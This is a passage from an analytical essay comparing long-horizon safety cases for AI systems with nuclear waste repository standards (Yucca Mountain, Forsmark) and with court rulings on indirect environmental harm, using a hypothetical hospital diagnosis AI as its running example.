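The D.C. Circuit also had to decide whether anyone had the right to sue over such a distant harm. One member of the environmental groups lived eighteen miles from Yucca Mountain, and radioactive material might not reach his community for thousands of years. The judges accepted his claim because they considered it harm enough that the government planned to bury 70,000 tonnes of waste near his home. A future patient of the hospital diagnosis system would find it harder to show a comparable harm at the time of release.

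The EPA responded with a standard covering a million years. It first proposed a limit of 350 millirem a year for the later period, then lowered it after many people objected. The final version is *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008).

| Version | Yearly limit to 10,000 years | Yearly limit from 10,000 to 1 million years |
|---|---|---|
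| 2001 rule | 15 millirem | None |
| 2005 proposal | 15 millirem, judged by the mean | 350 millirem, judged by the median |
| 2008 rule | 15 millirem, judged by the mean | 100 millirem, judged by the mean |

The change from median to mean matters as much as the lower limit. Suppose that 90 of 100 simulations give a dose of 10 millirem and the other ten give 1,000. The median is 10, well below the proposed limit, but the mean is 109, which exceeds the final one. The same choice would determine whether an AI company reports route B, the diagnosis system's 2% chance of killing 10,000 people, as zero deaths (the median) or 200 (the mean).

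The rule also lets analysts ignore events with less than a one in 100 million chance of happening in any year. An event at that cut-off would still have about a 1% chance of happening within a million years.

The Energy Department applied for a licence for a repository at Yucca Mountain in 2008. The Obama administration abandoned the project two years later, and the site holds no waste, so nobody has yet relied on the million-year standard to open it.

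### Whether the looser limit is a form of discounting

Radiation limits for repositories normally contain no discount rate. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most countries follow, recommends that a repository expose people to no more than 30 millirem a year, "without any weighting of doses in the far future". The Academy described the principle behind such limits as fairness between generations, meaning that later people should face no greater risk than people would accept today.

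The limit works without a discount rate partly because it protects each person separately. Regulators don't add up future cancers and compare the total with the value of the electricity, so they have no total to discount. A discount would also be hard to justify to the people exposed, who bear the risk but never used the power.

An ordinary discount rate would give absurd results over these periods. Suppose a regulator let the 15-millirem annual limit rise by 1.5% a year, Britain's discount rate for risks to health. The limit would reach 100 millirem after about 127 years. After 700 years, it would allow a yearly dose that would kill about half the people exposed if they received it all at once.

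The EPA's later limit is much milder than that. It rises once, by a factor of about 6.7, and then stays the same for 990,000 years. The EPA still accepts more risk for people who live later. It estimates the yearly risk of fatal cancer at about 1 in 116,000 under the earlier limit of 15 millirem and about 1 in 17,000 under the later limit of 100 millirem.

The EPA justified the increase mainly by citing uncertainty, and it tested how fast that uncertainty grows. Its analysts built a simplified model of the site and assumed that just enough containers had failed to give a mean dose of 15 millirem at 10,000 years. When they ran the model forward to the time of the highest dose, the spread between low and high estimates grew about a hundredfold.

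This uncertainty is a good reason to distrust the later estimates, but a poor reason to accept a higher mean dose. A mean of 100 millirem represents more expected harm than a mean of 15, however wide the range around it. A cautious regulator could even lower the limit to leave a margin for error. The EPA has a stronger practical argument that the models can't reliably distinguish between designs whose doses differ by so little so far into the future. A good design might then fail a stricter limit because of how someone set up the model.

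The EPA also argued that people disagree about what they owe to distant generations, how long the obligation lasts and whether it changes over time. This argument is closer to pure time preference, since it allows the obligation to weaken merely because the harm comes later. The International Commission moved partway in this direction in 2007, when it suggested that decision-makers could consider giving less weight to doses in the distant future, although it based this on uncertainty.

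The looser limit is therefore partly a discount, but a bounded one, because 100 millirem a year is the most that radiation authorities now allow a member of the public to receive from all artificial sources combined, apart from medical treatment. An AI company couldn't cite the rule as a precedent for discounting deaths in 2055, since the EPA applies no discount for the first 10,000 years.

### How a Swedish company argued compliance

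Sweden's rules are stricter in one respect. The yearly risk of harm to a person in the most exposed group must stay below one in a million, which corresponds to a dose of about 1.4 millirem. The developer must use quantitative analysis to cover the first thousand years after closure, and for the period after that must examine various ways the repository and its surroundings could develop.

In 2011 the Swedish nuclear waste company SKB published SR-Site, a safety assessment for a repository at Forsmark, on the Baltic coast. SKB planned to put spent fuel in about 6,000 copper canisters, surround them with clay and bury them nearly 500 metres down in hard rock. SKB started from the canister's job of keeping the fuel sealed in and worked out how the canister could fail. Corrosion could eat through the copper, the pressure under an ice sheet could crush the canister, or rock shifting in an earthquake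 could shear it.

SKB then assessed each of these a million years into the future, assuming repeated ice ages like the last one. It ruled out crushing. Corrosion remained possible because water from melting glaciers might wash away some of the clay and let corrosive groundwater reach the copper. For corrosion and earthquakes, SKB calculated how many canisters might fail and what dose people living above them would receive, and found that the risk stayed below the legal limit throughout. It also calculated what would happen if barriers were missing, to show how much each contributed.

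Critics could challenge specific steps in this argument because SKB had written them down. Some researchers claimed that copper could corrode even in water without oxygen, and faster than SKB assumed. In 2018 a Swedish environmental court advised the government not to approve the repository without better evidence about the canisters. SKB supplied more research, and the government approved the repository in 2022. Not everyone accepts SKB's answer on corrosion, but scientists can test the disputed claim in a laboratory now.

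SKB's method would suit route B quite well. The hospital company could start with what has to keep working, the correct diagnosis of patients, and list every way it could fail. This is less likely to miss a route than starting from one imagined chain of events.

### Burning the oil

The question of indirect harm is more pressing for environmental permits, because the worst effects often depend on what other businesses do. The UK and US supreme courts gave nearly opposite answers within a year of each other, though under different laws.

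In 2019 Surrey County Council allowed a company to extract oil for twenty years at Horse Hill, near Gatwick Airport. British law required the company to assess the project's significant direct and indirect effects on the climate. Its assessment counted only the greenhouse gases released at the site, about 140,000 tonnes. Burning the oil would release more than 10 million tonnes, so the assessment covered little more than 1% of the total. Sarah Finch, a local campaigner, challenged the permission.

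In *Finch v Surrey County Council* (2024), the UK Supreme Court ruled for Finch by three votes to two. Lord Leggatt, who wrote the main judgment, noted that everyone agreed the oil would be refined and then burned. Extracting it therefore made the emissions inevitable, which he regarded as an unusually strong causal connection. The emissions were also easy to estimate from the quantity of oil. It made no difference that they would happen elsewhere, or that refiners and drivers would act in between.

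The council had also argued that it could leave control of those emissions to other regulators. Lord Leggatt rejected this because an assessment is meant to inform the decision and the public, and the council could still approve the project after reading it. Lord Sales dissented. He thought that emissions from burning the oil were not effects of the extraction project, and that national government was better placed than a county council to deal with them.

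The American case concerned a proposed 88-mile railway in Utah to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The federal Surface Transportation Board wrote an environmental report of more than 3,600 pages before approving the line. The report did not fully assess the extra drilling that the railway might encourage, or the refining of the oil along the Gulf Coast and elsewhere. An appeals court found this assessment inadequate.

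In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the US Supreme Court reversed that decision 8-0. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, held that the board had to assess the railway but not separate projects before or after it. Such projects break the legal chain of causation even if the agency can foresee them. He also noted that the board had no authority over drilling or refining, and told courts to give agencies wide latitude in deciding how far their reviews should extend. Justice Sotomayor and two others agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the law didn't allow the board to reject the railway over what people might do with the oil.

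| Issue | *Finch* | *Seven County* |
|---|---|---|
| Causation | Extraction made the burning inevitable | Separate projects broke the chain |
| Foreseeability | The council had to count emissions that the developer could readily estimate | Foreseeing an effect wasn't enough to require its assessment |
| The regulator's powers | Lack of control over the burning was no excuse | Lack of authority over drilling and refining was a reason to leave them out |
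| Who sets the scope | The court, on the agreed facts | Mostly the agency |

Neither court excluded a harm merely because it was delayed. Kavanaugh accepted that a project's own effects may count even if they occur far away or later in time, such as run-off that harms fish many miles downriver. Antibiotic resistance is similar because it comes from ordinary use of the medical assistant and spreads. A developer could not easily argue that its own patients' prescriptions were part of a separate project.

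Route B is harder to fit under either judgment. Medical schools decide for themselves what to teach, so a company could cite *Seven County* and argue that their decisions are separate from its own. *Finch* doesn't clearly help a critic either, since a harm with a 2% chance is far from inevitable. Lord Leggatt contrasted oil with steel, which has so many uses that a steelmaker could not usefully estimate the emissions from all of them. A general-purpose model is more like steel, while a product sold for diagnosing hospital patients has one main use and is closer to oil.

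The argument about powers favours including the harm. The transportation board couldn't stop anyone from drilling, and three justices thought it couldn't refuse the railway because of the drilling either. An AI company can change its own system before release or refuse to release it for any reason, so its lack of authority over medical schools doesn't excuse it from assessing route B.

British courts have also been sceptical of the claim that a rival would cause the same harm anyway. In September 2024 the High Court cancelled the permission for a coal mine at Whitehaven, in Cumbria, partly because the government had wrongly accepted that the mine's coal would simply replace coal from elsewhere. An AI company makes a similar assumption if it expects every user of a withheld assistant to switch to a competitor.

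### Where the comparison with AI fails

Rock and radioactive isotopes follow known physical laws. Iodine-129, which engineers expected to bury at Yucca Mountain, has a half-life of about 17 million years, and people's beliefs don't affect how it decays. Analysts can check a groundwater model against two million years of geological evidence, but nobody has a comparable record of how hospitals behave once AI makes most of their diagnoses.

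But the AI forecasts cover a far shorter time. The Academy thought that people could extrapolate human activity with reasonable confidence for decades, or at most a few centuries, and route B takes thirty years. (It was thinking partly of where people near Yucca Mountain might live and farm, which probably changes more slowly than the use of AI.)

The Yucca Mountain rule requires analysts to vary the climate and geology but to keep human knowledge, technology and society as they are today, so that they don't have to guess how society will change. That is sensible for a repository, where the danger comes from water and corroding metal. If the hospital company did the same, it would assume that medical schools will always teach unaided diagnosis, and its safety case would leave out route B.

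A nuclear waste repository also has one operator, who knows what is in it. Ten companies' AI assistants might all contribute to antibiotic resistance, and no company can measure what the other nine contribute. Environmental permits are a closer match, since many oil wells contribute to the same warming. But even *Finch* only requires each developer to report its own emissions, and doesn't limit total emissions across developers.

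People also adapt to AI and come to depend on it, as the hospitals and medical schools do in route B, whereas nobody depends on buried waste. Publishing a safety case for an AI system could also change the behavior it describes, which isn't a concern with the rock around a waste repository.

### Practices that carry over

Despite these differences, AI developers could adopt several practices from the two fields. One is to assess the period when the harm is likely to be greatest. For route B, that means assessing year 30, even if the company has to write a new safety case every year. The EPA set a numerical limit for the later period despite a hundredfold growth in uncertainty. The analysts' range for route B, from 0.66% to 6.1%, is narrow by comparison, although it is based on much weaker evidence.

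Repository developers refuse to rely on future care, but that rule is too strict to apply to AI unchanged. The hospitals will probably still exist in thirty years, and it would be odd to assume that their staff will notice nothing. The company could give its reviewers two figures, such as the 200 expected deaths without correction and the 88 with it, and reduce the uncorrected figure only for remedies already funded and tested. Otherwise it could make almost any slow harm look small by assuming that later managers will be careful.

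A regulator could also prescribe some scenarios, as nuclear regulators do for accidental drilling into buried waste. It might tell every maker of diagnosis systems to assume that no doctor can work unaided and that the system fails everywhere on the same morning, and to estimate how many patients would die in the first month. Companies couldn't choose convenient assumptions about medical schools, and reviewers could see whether a backup helped. The result wouldn't show how likely the failure is, so it couldn't replace the estimate of expected harm, but it would be most useful where nobody can justify a probability.

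Radiation protection handles harms with many contributors through apportionment. Authorities give each source a share of the 100 millirem, so that several facilities can operate without together exceeding the total. The EPA apportioned the dose this way when it set a 15-millirem limit for Yucca Mountain. For the later period, it allowed the repository the whole 100 millirem because other sources near the site were negligible. A health regulator that set prescribing allowances for AI medical assistants couldn't give one company the whole total while nine others were selling similar products.

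Repository programmes also proceed in stages, and their operators can still retrieve the waste before final closure if the safety case proves wrong. AI companies can do something similar by expanding access gradually, if each expansion depends on measures such as doctors' accuracy when they work without AI. But they would have less time than a repository's operators, who can leave a tunnel open for decades while they study it.
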